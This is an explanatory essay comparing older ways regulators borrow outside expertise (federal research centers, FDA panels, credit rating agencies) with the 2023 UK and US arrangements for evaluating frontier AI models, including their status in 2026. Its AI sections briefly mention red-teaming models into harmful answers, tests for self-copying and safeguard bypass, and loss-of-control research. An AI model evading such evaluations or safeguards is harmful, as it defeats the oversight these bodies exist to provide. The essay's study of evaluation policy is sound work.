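# Outside experts in regulation: older models and the AI arrangements of 2023

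## Three older models of outside expertise and the problem of capture

Regulators often have to judge things that the industry they oversee understands better than they do, such as how to keep aircraft apart in crowded airspace, whether a new drug works, or how likely a company is to repay its bonds. For most of the past century, US agencies have relied on research contractors, panels of scientists and private firms outside government for part of that judgment. But people who know an industry well have often worked for it, sold to it or trained alongside its staff. Governments faced the same problem in 2023, when they began looking for people who could assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many of the people with the right skills worked for the companies that build those models.

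### Why regulators borrow expertise

Low government pay has long been a reason to rely on outside experts. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, traces the first government-sponsored research centers to the Second World War, when limits on federal salaries and hiring kept the military from employing the specialists it needed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the pay cap for nearly all federal workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. The Federation is arguing for a new laboratory, so it may stress the problem, but there would still be a gap even if its figures were considerably too high.

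Some skills are also too rare, or needed too seldom, to justify a permanent post. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold in the United States, faced this problem in 1962, when Congress told it to judge whether new drugs were effective as well as safe. The agency had too few staff who could do that, according to *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023). It also had a backlog of thousands of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. It contracted with the National Academy of Sciences, whose expert panels reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations between 1966 and 1970.

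The FDA later hired the experts it had lacked but kept consulting outsiders, which suggests that it was getting something besides knowledge from them. The FDA says its advisers are meant to improve its decisions and lend credibility to its product reviews. A company whose drug the agency has turned down, or a patient who doubts a drug it has approved, may accept the decision more readily if independent specialists reached it too. The advisers can lend this credibility only while people believe they are independent.

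Saving money is a fairly weak reason to use outside experts. Part-time advisers cost little between meetings, but a standing research center can be expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), written for Congress, describes center staff working beside federal employees who earned much less, and a wider belief that the centers were an expensive way to get government work done. The higher pay was deliberate, because the government wanted the best quality it could get without needless expense, not the lowest price for acceptable quality that it looks for in most purchasing.

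### What capture is and how it happens

Capture occurs when a regulator, or an expert it relies on, comes to serve the regulated industry's interests instead of the public's. In the best-known version of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture does not require bribery or even bad faith, and it is hard to detect from results. A panel may vote for a company's drug because it favors the company or because the drug works. Most safeguards therefore target the conditions that make capture likely, rather than trying to determine whether a particular judgment was corrupt.

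Money is the most obvious route to capture. An expert may own shares in a company or depend on its research grants or fees. An expert who wants next year's contract can tell which answers would put it at risk, so nobody has to ask for a favorable one.

Career prospects have much the same effect but are harder to see. A specialist who hopes to join a company in two years has a reason to avoid offending it today, but has not yet received any payment to report on a disclosure form. Movement in the other direction also matters, because former employees bring friendships and habits of thought into a regulator along with useful knowledge.

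An expert with no stake in the industry can still be misled if they depend on it for information. If the company runs the tests, holds the data and decides what to hand over, an honest reviewer may reach the company's conclusion because they never saw evidence for any other. A company can also make its cooperation conditional, so a reviewer who presses too hard may lose the access they need.

Shared outlook is the least tangible route to capture. People who trained in the same departments, go to the same conferences and admire the same work tend to agree about which risks are serious and which objections are naive. Disclosure does little to address this because there is no transaction to disclose. A shared view is not always mistaken, however, since specialists may agree because they have all looked at the evidence.

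When an agency borrows expertise, each of these influences can also reach it through the experts. An agency whose own staff have no ties to industry can still take its conclusions from a contractor or adviser who has them. The opposite danger is that experts will tell the agency that hires them what it wants to hear. This pressure works in the same way as capture, though it is not capture because the industry gains nothing by it as such. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a research center's standing as an honest broker depended at least as much on its distance from its government customers as on its distance from private business.

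### Federally funded research and development centers

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run, usually nonprofit organization that works for a US agency under a long-term agreement, with special access to information and limits on its outside work. The model grew out of the laboratories and research groups that the government set up during the Second World War, mostly at universities, to develop radar, the proximity fuze and nuclear weapons, and to apply scientific methods to military operations. After the war, most of the scientists wanted to return to their universities. The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep some of them, and the Cold War gave the government a reason to pay for it. The Office of Technology Assessment counts more than 70 such centers for defense alone between the start of the Second World War and 1991. The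 name FFRDC dates from 1967. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) lists 41 of them under 12 sponsoring agencies.

MITRE, a nonprofit that operates several of these centers, came out of an air defense project. In the 1950s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory was designing SAGE, a network of radars and computers meant to detect incoming bombers. As SAGE moved from an experiment to a working military system, people began to doubt that a university should run it. According to MITRE, it was formed in response on July 21, 1958, and took over the systems engineering along with more than 480 Lincoln Laboratory employees.

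The sponsoring agency asks the questions, within a mission that both sides have agreed in advance. The center sends back studies, prototypes, designs or technical specifications, and the agency decides what to do with them. For this work, the center may see government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor would never get, including trade secrets. In exchange, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the defense centers agreed not to make a profit, manufacture products, take commercial clients or compete for federal work. The reasoning is that an organization with nothing to sell has less reason to slant its advice. The relationship is also meant to last. An agreement runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review. Gallo cites one energy laboratory that has worked under the same contract since 1964.

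Most sponsors are not regulators. The Departments of Energy and Defense sponsor 26 of the 41 centers, and they mainly want help with building and buying things. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets and enforces aviation safety rules, is an exception. MITRE has run the FAA's center, the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development, since 1990. The FAA's *FY 2027 President's Budget Submission* describes the center's work as technical analyses, prototypes and operational concepts. Congress provided $55 million for the center in fiscal year 2026, and the FAA requested $40 million for 2027. MITRE's *Shaping the Future of Aerospace* (2025) describes one product, a risk assessment tool that points FAA staff to the highest-risk events so that they can investigate those events more deeply and decide for themselves what they mean.

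The FAA is an imperfect example, though, because it also runs the country's air traffic control. Much of the work in its budget request concerns modernizing that system, so the agency is buying advice at least as much as an operator as it is as a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better example. The National Science Foundation's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* lists the commission as the sponsor of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, which the nonprofit Southwest Research Institute runs in San Antonio.

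### Advisory committees and the FDA's panels

An advisory committee is a group with non-government members that a US agency sets up or uses to get advice. Such groups multiplied after the Second World War, and by 1970 Congress was worried about their number, cost and conduct. Many met in private. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, quote a 1972 Senate report which warned, in terms close to a description of capture, that without public scrutiny "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision makers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed the same year, requires committees to have a charter, a balanced membership and, as a rule, open meetings. It also limits them to giving advice and leaves the final decision to federal officials. The government reported 1,021 committees under the act in fiscal year 2023.

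The FDA's 33 advisory committees are among the best known. One of them, for medical devices, is divided into 18 specialist panels. A committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including physicians, statisticians and other scientists, who serve one to four years. The agency can add temporary members for a particular meeting. Most committees also include a consumer representative and an industry representative. The expert members typically become "special government employees", a status that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* describes as temporary federal employment for no more than 130 days in a year. They can therefore hold other jobs, which is why the FDA is able to recruit them and also why their outside interests matter.

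The head of the FDA division reviewing a product usually decides whether to call a meeting. FDA staff set the agenda and write the questions, and committee members, however independent, can vote only on those questions. At a typical meeting the company presents its case, the FDA presents its own analysis, members of the public have about an hour to speak, and the committee discusses the evidence and votes. The agency receives the vote and a transcript of the experts' reasoning. It generally follows the advice but is not required to. Daval and Kesselheim point out how much control this leaves with the agency, which does not routinely explain why it called a committee, why it chose those questions or what it did with the answers.

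### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency is a private firm that grades how likely a borrower or security is to default. The three largest are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Their long-term grades run from AAA (Aaa at Moody's), the safest, down to C or D. The business began without help from regulators. In 1909 John Moody started selling investors a book of grades for railroad bonds, and for decades the readers of ratings paid for them. The large agencies have since moved to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a security pays for its rating.

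A company or government that wants to sell bonds usually asks an agency for a credit rating and supplies financial information, some of it confidential. The agency's analysts study the material, an internal committee votes on a grade, and the agency publishes it. The agency normally keeps monitoring the borrower and may later raise or lower the grade.

Financial regulators wrote the private agencies' grades into their rules rather than asking the agencies about particular bonds. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to let brokers hold less capital against highly rated debt if the grades came from a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO), its term for a rating agency whose grades it accepted. Other rules used ratings to limit what banks and money market funds could own. The appeal was that no regulator had the staff to assess every bond on the market,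 and the agencies were already doing it at someone else's expense. But a change of grade could now alter a bank's or a broker's legal position without any official having looked at the analysis behind it. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to take ratings out of their rules.

### Three different kinds of expert

These are three different kinds of arrangement. An FFRDC is a contractor that works for the government. An FDA committee is a panel of individuals who give the government a few days of their time. A rating agency is a private firm paid by the party it judges.

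Each model is open to capture in a different way. The contractor has given up industry clients, so its main financial temptation is to please its sponsor, though its staff still share a profession with the engineers whose systems they study. Committee members depend on the FDA for very little, but some have grants, consulting work or hopes of a job in the industry, and much of the evidence they see comes from the company. The rating agency's problem is the most obvious, because a disappointed customer can take its next bond to a competitor. Rating agencies have always answered that investors would stop trusting careless grades and issuers would then stop paying for them. That gives the agencies some reason to be careful, but less when a rule requires investors to use the grades whether they trust them or not.

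A safeguard that suits one model may therefore be useless or do serious damage in another. A ban on commercial clients can work for a center with a guaranteed sponsor. The same ban could keep many of the specialists who have run clinical trials off a drug panel, and it would put an issuer-paid rating agency out of business. An AI evaluator, meaning an organization outside the developer that tests an AI model or reviews the developer's safety claims, could operate under any of these models, and its weak points would depend on which one it used.

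Governments have used six main safeguards to keep outside experts honest and useful. Rules on selection and payment determine who picks the expert and who pays for the work. Conflict screening looks for financial and professional ties, so that an agency can exclude an expert or issue a conflict-of-interest waiver, which is written permission to take part anyway. Access rights let the expert reach the relevant data, people and products without relying on the company's goodwill. Publicity lets outsiders see and criticize the expert's evidence, reasoning and interests. The legal force of the expert's opinion determines whether a regulator may ignore it, must respond to it or must act on it. Oversight gives somebody the power to inspect the expert's work and to penalize or replace an expert who does it badly.

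## What governments arranged for AI in 2023

In 2023, Britain hired researchers into a ministry and signed up outside groups to work with them to find out what frontier models could do. The United States began with promises from AI companies and a public hacking event, and brought in a federal agency only in the autumn.

### The United Kingdom's Frontier AI Taskforce

The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When he arrived in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. In the taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, because AI companies would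 otherwise be "marking their own homework".

Hogarth tracked progress by adding up the research team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total went from three in June to 50 after 11 weeks, and the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 on October 30. The measure is crude because it leaves out what people did in those years and for whom. Recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as universities and nonprofits.

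Hogarth said recruitment was the hardest part of the job, since the government could not match company pay. It could offer a public mission, and it did not always ask people to give up their old posts. Yarin Gal, for example, became the Taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford.

Outside organizations supplied much of the remaining expertise. The Taskforce had 11 partners by October 30, most of them small and several of them nonprofits:

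- ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, worked on risks just beyond the current frontier. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and RAND, a policy research organization that also runs federally funded research centers for the US military, contributed to the same effort.
- The security firm Trail of Bits studied how frontier AI might affect cybersecurity.
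- The Collective Intelligence Project lent the Taskforce its co-founders, who were to design tests of a model's social effects.
- The Center for AI Safety helped it reach the wider scientific community before an international summit in November.
- Apollo Research advised on how people might lose control of AI systems.
- OpenMined worked on software to help governments and research groups carry out safety research.
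- The other three were the AI firms Advai and Faculty and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

Some of these experts had worked for the companies whose models they would examine. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits work, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, while working at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, had run a research team at OpenAI and then co-founded ARC, the parent organization of ARC Evals. These ties are not evidence of bias, and it would have been hard to find people who understood these systems and had no ties to the companies that built them. The Taskforce applied its department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy to its appointments.

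The advisory board had seven members at first. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were Christiano, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the physician Helen Stokes-Lampard and the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who was also helping to prepare the summit for the prime minister. The board had little in common with an FDA advisory committee. Hogarth introduced the members by their credentials and did not mention votes, public meetings or questions they had to answer.

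The Taskforce had no powers of its own over AI companies, so it needed a company's agreement to examine a model the company had not released. It was legally part of its department, whose top civil servant accounted for its spending and whose ministers answered to Parliament for it. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the department's secretary of state.

Several large companies promised in June to give the Taskforce access to their models. Hogarth wrote in September that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to "deep model access", so that government researchers would not be constrained in their tests. The promise was unusual, and Hogarth called it a world first, but at the end of October the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure the access.

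This expertise was first used to inform politicians. On the opening day of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, the Taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Nobody at the summit had to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to sell, but Hogarth hoped the demonstrations would make governments more aware of the risks before companies built more capable systems.

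A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the work would continue longer term in a new AI Safety Institute. At the summit, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* on February 5 that this testing had begun. By then, the institute had brought in 23 technical researchers and had more than 20 partner organizations. It was examining whether models could help attackers with chemical, biological or cyber weapons, how models affected society, how well they could act on their own and how easily someone could get around their safeguards.

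### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first American arrangement let the companies choose the experts. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, which were public promises that no law directly enforced. One was to test their systems before release. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the testing would be "carried out in part by independent experts".

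The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is a little more specific. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. They would develop a detailed testing program, "including drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases that the commitments covered. They agreed to pay particular attention to five things:

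- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- the ability to find and exploit software flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- bias and other harms to society

A company could keep this promise without giving up much control. The text did not define "independent" or set a minimum share of the testing for outsiders. It did not require the experts to report to the government, or the company to delay a release if the experts found something alarming. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, an Associated Press story on PBS from the day of the announcement, pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

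Other promises partly filled the gap. The companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had done and the results of adversarial testing, though they could withhold details of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. These reports would still be the companies' own accounts of tests they had arranged. The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who found and reported flaws.

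The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover systems already on the market. It is unclear whether the frontier meant the best models of July 2023 or would move as better ones came out. If it moved, a company could release a very capable model that fell just short of a rival's, and these parts of the commitments would not apply to it.

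The White House called the commitments a first step toward binding obligations and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would be necessary. The companies intended to keep the commitments in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The public test at DEF CON

In August 2023, a crowd at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, evaluated AI systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) had announced in May that leading developers would open their existing systems to public evaluation there. Three outside groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, organized the evaluation. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built the testing platform.

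According to the organizers' release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, which works out at about 74 messages each. They tried to get models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI to produce harmful or false answers or fail in some other way. The participants included people from community organizations and 16 community colleges, so the group was much more varied than one a company would normally hire to test its product.

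The government's role was modest, and no official was waiting on the results to make a decision. Mislove (2023), an official of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office had given the organizers technical help with the design. The organizers would pass the data to the companies so that they could improve their models, and would later publish a report and try to give approved researchers access to the data. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the White House office and the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of lawmakers, also received results.

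Mislove concluded that the event had shown outside red-teaming to be an effective way to identify new risks, though the organizers were still analyzing the results. A large, varied crowd is probably good at finding odd failures and biased answers that specialists would not think to look for. It is less suited to judging whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, because few people in the room could tell whether a plausible answer would work.

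### Executive Order 14110 and the US AI Safety Institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their work, including their safety test results. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some authority over private industry for national defense. The requirement was stronger than anything in the July commitments, but once a company had reported, it could release its model without waiting for permission.

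Biden gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. NIST (2023) listed the agency's new tasks, which were to write a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, produce guidance on identifying AI-made content, create benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, and set up environments for testing those systems. The agency said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry" and other interested groups. Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI advisory board.

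The government announced the US AI Safety Institute at Bletchley on November 1. It was a new part of NIST, an agency with a long record in measurement and no role in approving products. Congress had not passed a law to create it. The institute's job was to improve how organizations test AI systems, to evaluate capabilities and risks with other agencies, and to compare methods with allied governments.

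### The US consortium

The institute sought outside help through a consortium. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited any organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, including universities, nonprofits, other government agencies and technology companies. An applicant sent a letter describing the role it wanted, the expertise it would bring and the products or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST picked from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

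Members had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a US federal laboratory and outside parties. NIST could make a separate arrangement with organizations legally barred from signing one. The agency expected members to provide expertise, models or data, infrastructure, or space for researchers and meetings. It received more than 600 letters by January 15, 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the consortium brought together more than 280 organizations.

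These terms make sense for joint research. NIST wanted a wide range of skills quickly, and nobody can develop a good test for frontier models without access to some of them and help from people who know how they work. Companies also normally take part in writing technical standards. But the consortium's tasks included guidance on red-teaming and benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, so a developer could help write the tests that others would later apply to its own models. First-come selection also gave NIST no way to keep the membership balanced, which is required of a federal advisory committee.

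The institute did not plan to get all of its outside research through the consortium. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee complained about a planned NIST research award to RAND.

### Why none of this led to a legal decision

No body in either country could license a frontier model or block its release on safety grounds, though laws on matters such as fraud and discrimination still applied to AI products. Governments were borrowing experts to learn about risks. A specialist who found that a model could help someone build a weapon could tell the company, a minister or perhaps the public, but the company decided whether to delay the release, fix the problem or carry on.

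The older models were tied much more closely to decisions, such as whether to approve a drug or how much capital a broker had to hold. FFRDCs are the closest match to the 2023 arrangements, but even they usually work for an agency that is about to buy, build or regulate something.

Governments had a reasonable case for learning more about models before licensing them. A licensing regulator needs some idea of what counts as a pass, and in 2023 nobody had tests that could determine that. In the July commitments, the companies and the White House acknowledged that model evaluation was still an open area of research. Britain was only beginning to build a team that could evaluate models.

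A shortage of expert staff would not have been enough of a reason, however, because the FDA got around its own shortage in the 1960s by borrowing specialists. Those specialists could look for evidence from controlled clinical trials, a method that medicine already accepted, but AI evaluators had no such method.

Because no approval was at stake in 2023, an AI company had less to gain from influencing an evaluator than a drug company has from influencing a committee. It also had less to lose by refusing to cooperate, since it faced some bad publicity at most, whereas a drug company that withholds its trial data cannot sell the drug.

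### What became of each arrangement by late 2026

The British institute has lasted best. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still tests models, sometimes with its American counterpart. Its budget is about eight times the American center's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's first partners, is now called METR.

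Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the US Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Another order, published in the Federal Register on January 31, 2025, directed White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under Executive Order 14110.

The US institute survived but has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would be industry's main contact in the government, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome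 for American companies.

The second change followed Trump's order of September 29, 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

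The center still tests models only by agreement with their developers. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill to give the center a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

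The center's position inside the government looks insecure. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but in early December NIST was still inviting comments on the center's new testing guidance.

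In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, broadened its purpose to put more emphasis on innovation and on getting people to use American AI, and gave it six task groups. One of the groups revives an earlier one on chemical and biological security. NIST invited new members on the same terms as before, selecting them on a first-come basis and requiring a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

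The July 2023 commitments did not lead to the federal legislation the White House had wanted, and the government has since returned to asking companies for promises. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that technology executives signed a separate accord on the day of the order. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor this.

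## Who chooses and pays the expert

An expert who relies on a company for work has a reason to please it, and the company has a reason to hire experts who are likely to reach conclusions it likes. In most fields it is hard to tell how much this affects the expert's conclusions. Credit ratings are an exception, because the large agencies changed who paid them, later faced a new competitor, and published decades of ratings that economists could compare with how the bonds performed.

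### From investors to issuers

Investors paid for credit ratings until the early 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. When investors paid, a subscriber could pass ratings on to people who had not paid, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites another economist's observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying.

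The fee is small next to the value of a good grade. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of most deals, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could cost up to $212,500. If a better grade lowered the interest rate on that bond by a tenth of a percentage point, the company would save $500,000 a year.

Dependence on fees is one problem. Another is the issuer's freedom to choose among agencies, which would bias published grades even if every agency were honest.

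### How shopping biases honest grades

Suppose a bond deserves an A, and several agencies grade it honestly. Each agency is equally likely to give it the right grade, a grade one step too high (A+) or a grade one step too low (A−), so each is right on average. The agencies make their mistakes independently.

The issuer asks three agencies for a preliminary opinion, pays only for the most favorable one and lets that agency publish its grade. The published grade will be too low only if all three agencies came in low, which happens one time in 27. It will be too high if at least one of them came in high, which happens 19 times in 27. This is called ratings shopping, and it gets worse as the issuer asks more agencies:

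| Opinions sought | Published grade too high | Correct | Too low | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | None |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0.44 steps too high |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 0.67 steps too high |
| 5 | 87% | 13% | Under 1% | 0.86 steps too high |

An inspector who examined any one of these agencies would find nothing wrong with it. Investors see only one grade and cannot know that two other agencies judged the security less favorably. The bias grows as the agencies disagree more. If they erred by two steps instead of one, the average error would double, so shopping should do more damage where securities are complicated and hard to judge.

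Companies selling ordinary bonds have less room to avoid an unwelcome rating. Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and they can do so from published accounts. An issuer that refuses to pay for a bad rating therefore cannot keep it from investors. To rate packages of loans and other debts, however, an agency needs information that only the issuer has, so the issuer can prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding it.

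### What happened to the grades

In 1974 S&P began charging bond issuers instead of investors, which made a good natural experiment because Moody's was already charging issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were still paying S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's. After the change, its grades rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the typical issuer's interest bill by roughly $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

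Comparing S&P's grades with Moody's rules out the explanation that bonds in general had become safer. It does not show which of S&P's two standards was more accurate, and S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying. But Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had been correcting a standard that was too strict in general, it would probably have raised other issuers' grades too.

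Regulators and legislators often recommended more competition as a cure for bad ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea using the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where they faced more competition.

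Where Fitch's share grew, the grades from S&P and Moody's rose and became less informative. They matched the market's pricing of bonds less closely and predicted default less well. In one test, where Fitch's share of the industry was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

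Shopping doesn't explain this result well, since both older agencies were grading nearly every bond anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. Careful work costs money now and brings in business later, so an agency that expects to lose some of that business to a rival has less reason to do it.

But Fitch did not gain market share at random. Becker and Milbourn tried to correct for this by predicting each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share, and still concluded that competition had lowered quality. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reopened the question over the same problem. Evidence from government bonds offers some support for the original finding. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher grades after Fitch gained market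 share, but lower grades after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools loans, bonds or similar debts and sells claims on the pool in layers. The safest layer is repaid first and usually receives an AAA grade. The seller wants this layer to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on it. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading rating agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its main model implied.

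The fullest figures are in an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009). The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of deals, and the average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points. Among the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, the model supported an AAA layer of 42.6%, but the agency allowed 69.4%. Among the fifth that did best, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, AAA layers were about the same size in deals of different quality.

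An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, but Griffin and Tang found that these did not explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later, so the agency's extra judgment seems to have made its grades less accurate. The study cannot prove that fees were the cause because it has no investor-paid agency for comparison. However, the deals that most needed help got the largest adjustments, which is what one would expect if fees were the cause.

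*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted CDO ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. It also found that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. This suggests that shopping was not the whole problem, since deals with two ratings should then have been safer.

### The defense of issuer payment

In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, Mandel (2020) argues that because issuers pay for ratings, agencies can publish them to the whole market, where investors, journalists and academics can criticize them. Agencies also publish their methods and know that people will investigate their decisions after the next crisis. Mandel thinks this scrutiny gives them a strong reason to be careful, even during a boom when fees are easy to earn.

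Investors also have a stake in the ratings they pay for. A fund that is about to buy a bond benefits from a cautious grade, because the bond will be cheaper. Once it owns the bond, it would prefer the agency to be slow to downgrade it. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which let investors earn the extra return while avoiding the capital requirements that normally came with it. Because rules relied on ratings, both buyers and sellers had a reason to want generous grades.

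Mandel also points out that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs from 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years than lower-rated ones. This is a limited defense of the agencies, because they could have put the securities in roughly the right order and still graded all of them far too high. A bank holding capital against an AAA security needs AAA to mean the same level of risk as it did before.

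The defense is more persuasive for ordinary corporate bonds, where several agencies publish grades and investors have plenty of other information. Mandel cites research in which bond buyers recognized upwardly biased ratings and demanded higher yields. But regulators and unsophisticated investors, who most need outside expertise, may accept the grade without correcting for bias.

### The rating board that Congress put off

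After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Senate voted to stop issuers of collateralized debt obligations and similar products from choosing their own credit rating agencies. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission would have assigned an agency to give each product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid the agency, but could no longer have rewarded a generous rating by choosing the same agency for its next deal.

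The final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation, did not adopt the proposal in that form but told the SEC to study the matter before acting. In 2012 Congress's audit office identified seven alternative ways of paying rating agencies, several of them untried. An SEC advisory committee was still discussing payment models in late 2019 and early 2020, and issuers had continued to choose their own agencies.

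Mandel gives two serious objections to assignment. An agency that will receive its share of the work anyway has little reason to do it well or to invest in better methods. Somebody also has to decide which agencies belong on the list, and if the government decides, an agency may hesitate to downgrade the government's debt.

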